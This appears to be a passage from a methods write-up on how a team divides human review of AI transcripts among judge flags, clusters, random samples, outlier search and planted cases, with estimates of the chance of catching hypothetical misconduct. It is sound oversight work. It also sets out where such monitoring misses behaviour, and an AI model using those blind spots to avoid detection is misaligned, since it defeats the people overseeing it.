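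The judge's flags get the largest share because they offer the best chance of finding B. If the 36 flagged cases of B make up most of a cluster of 55, reading two transcripts from that cluster gives an 88% chance of finding one. Reading 400 flags chosen at random would give a 77% chance, and the reviewer would not have a cluster in which to look for the rest.

The group comparison should use summaries that list unsupported claims, as described earlier. Even if the clusters are uninformative and these 250 reads are no better than a random sample from the new version, they have a 92% chance of including at least one case of A.

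Random sampling is the only source that doesn't depend on an embedding, a judge or a choice of groups. Its 200 reads have a 33% chance of finding A if the judge has not flagged those cases, and less than a 1% chance of finding B. If they find nothing, up to 1.5% of unflagged transcripts could still contain misconduct. Sampling becomes more useful when the team repeats it each week, because 15 weeks of similar traffic would provide the 3,000 unflagged reads used in the two-sample estimate.

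Searching for outliers alone is unlikely to find C. If C is one of 10,000 equally isolated transcripts, 150 reads have a 1.5% chance of including it. If the judge flags 1% of the harmless isolated transcripts and has a 90% chance of flagging C, reading all of the roughly 100 flagged transcripts gives nearly a 90% chance of finding it. However, the judge may wrongly flag strange transcripts more often than ordinary ones. At a false-flag rate of 5%, it would flag about 500 transcripts, and reading 100 of them would give only an 18% chance of finding C. The remaining 50 reads are for odd conduct that the judge does not flag.

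The first round of reading can show that this division is wrong. If the random transcripts contain a kind of misconduct that no other source found, it is probably fairly common, and the other methods have a serious gap. The team should then read more random transcripts until it understands the behavior well enough to describe it to a judge. If nearly every transcript the judge flags is a true case, the cutoff is probably too strict, and the team should lower it and read some of the newly flagged transcripts.

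For other problems, the team should improve how it selects transcripts before changing how many it reads. If most of the clusters typical of the new version come from new customers, the team should compare the versions within each type of task. If the outliers are mostly corrupted logs and rare languages, it should remove the corrupted logs and score each language separately.

Planted transcripts help the team interpret the result when a source turns up no real misconduct. If the outlier reads include most of the planted single cases but no real misconduct, there is probably little of that kind to find, and the team can safely read fewer outliers. If the reads miss the planted cases too, the result is no evidence that such misconduct is absent, and the team would do better to use those reads for another method until someone improves the outlier search.
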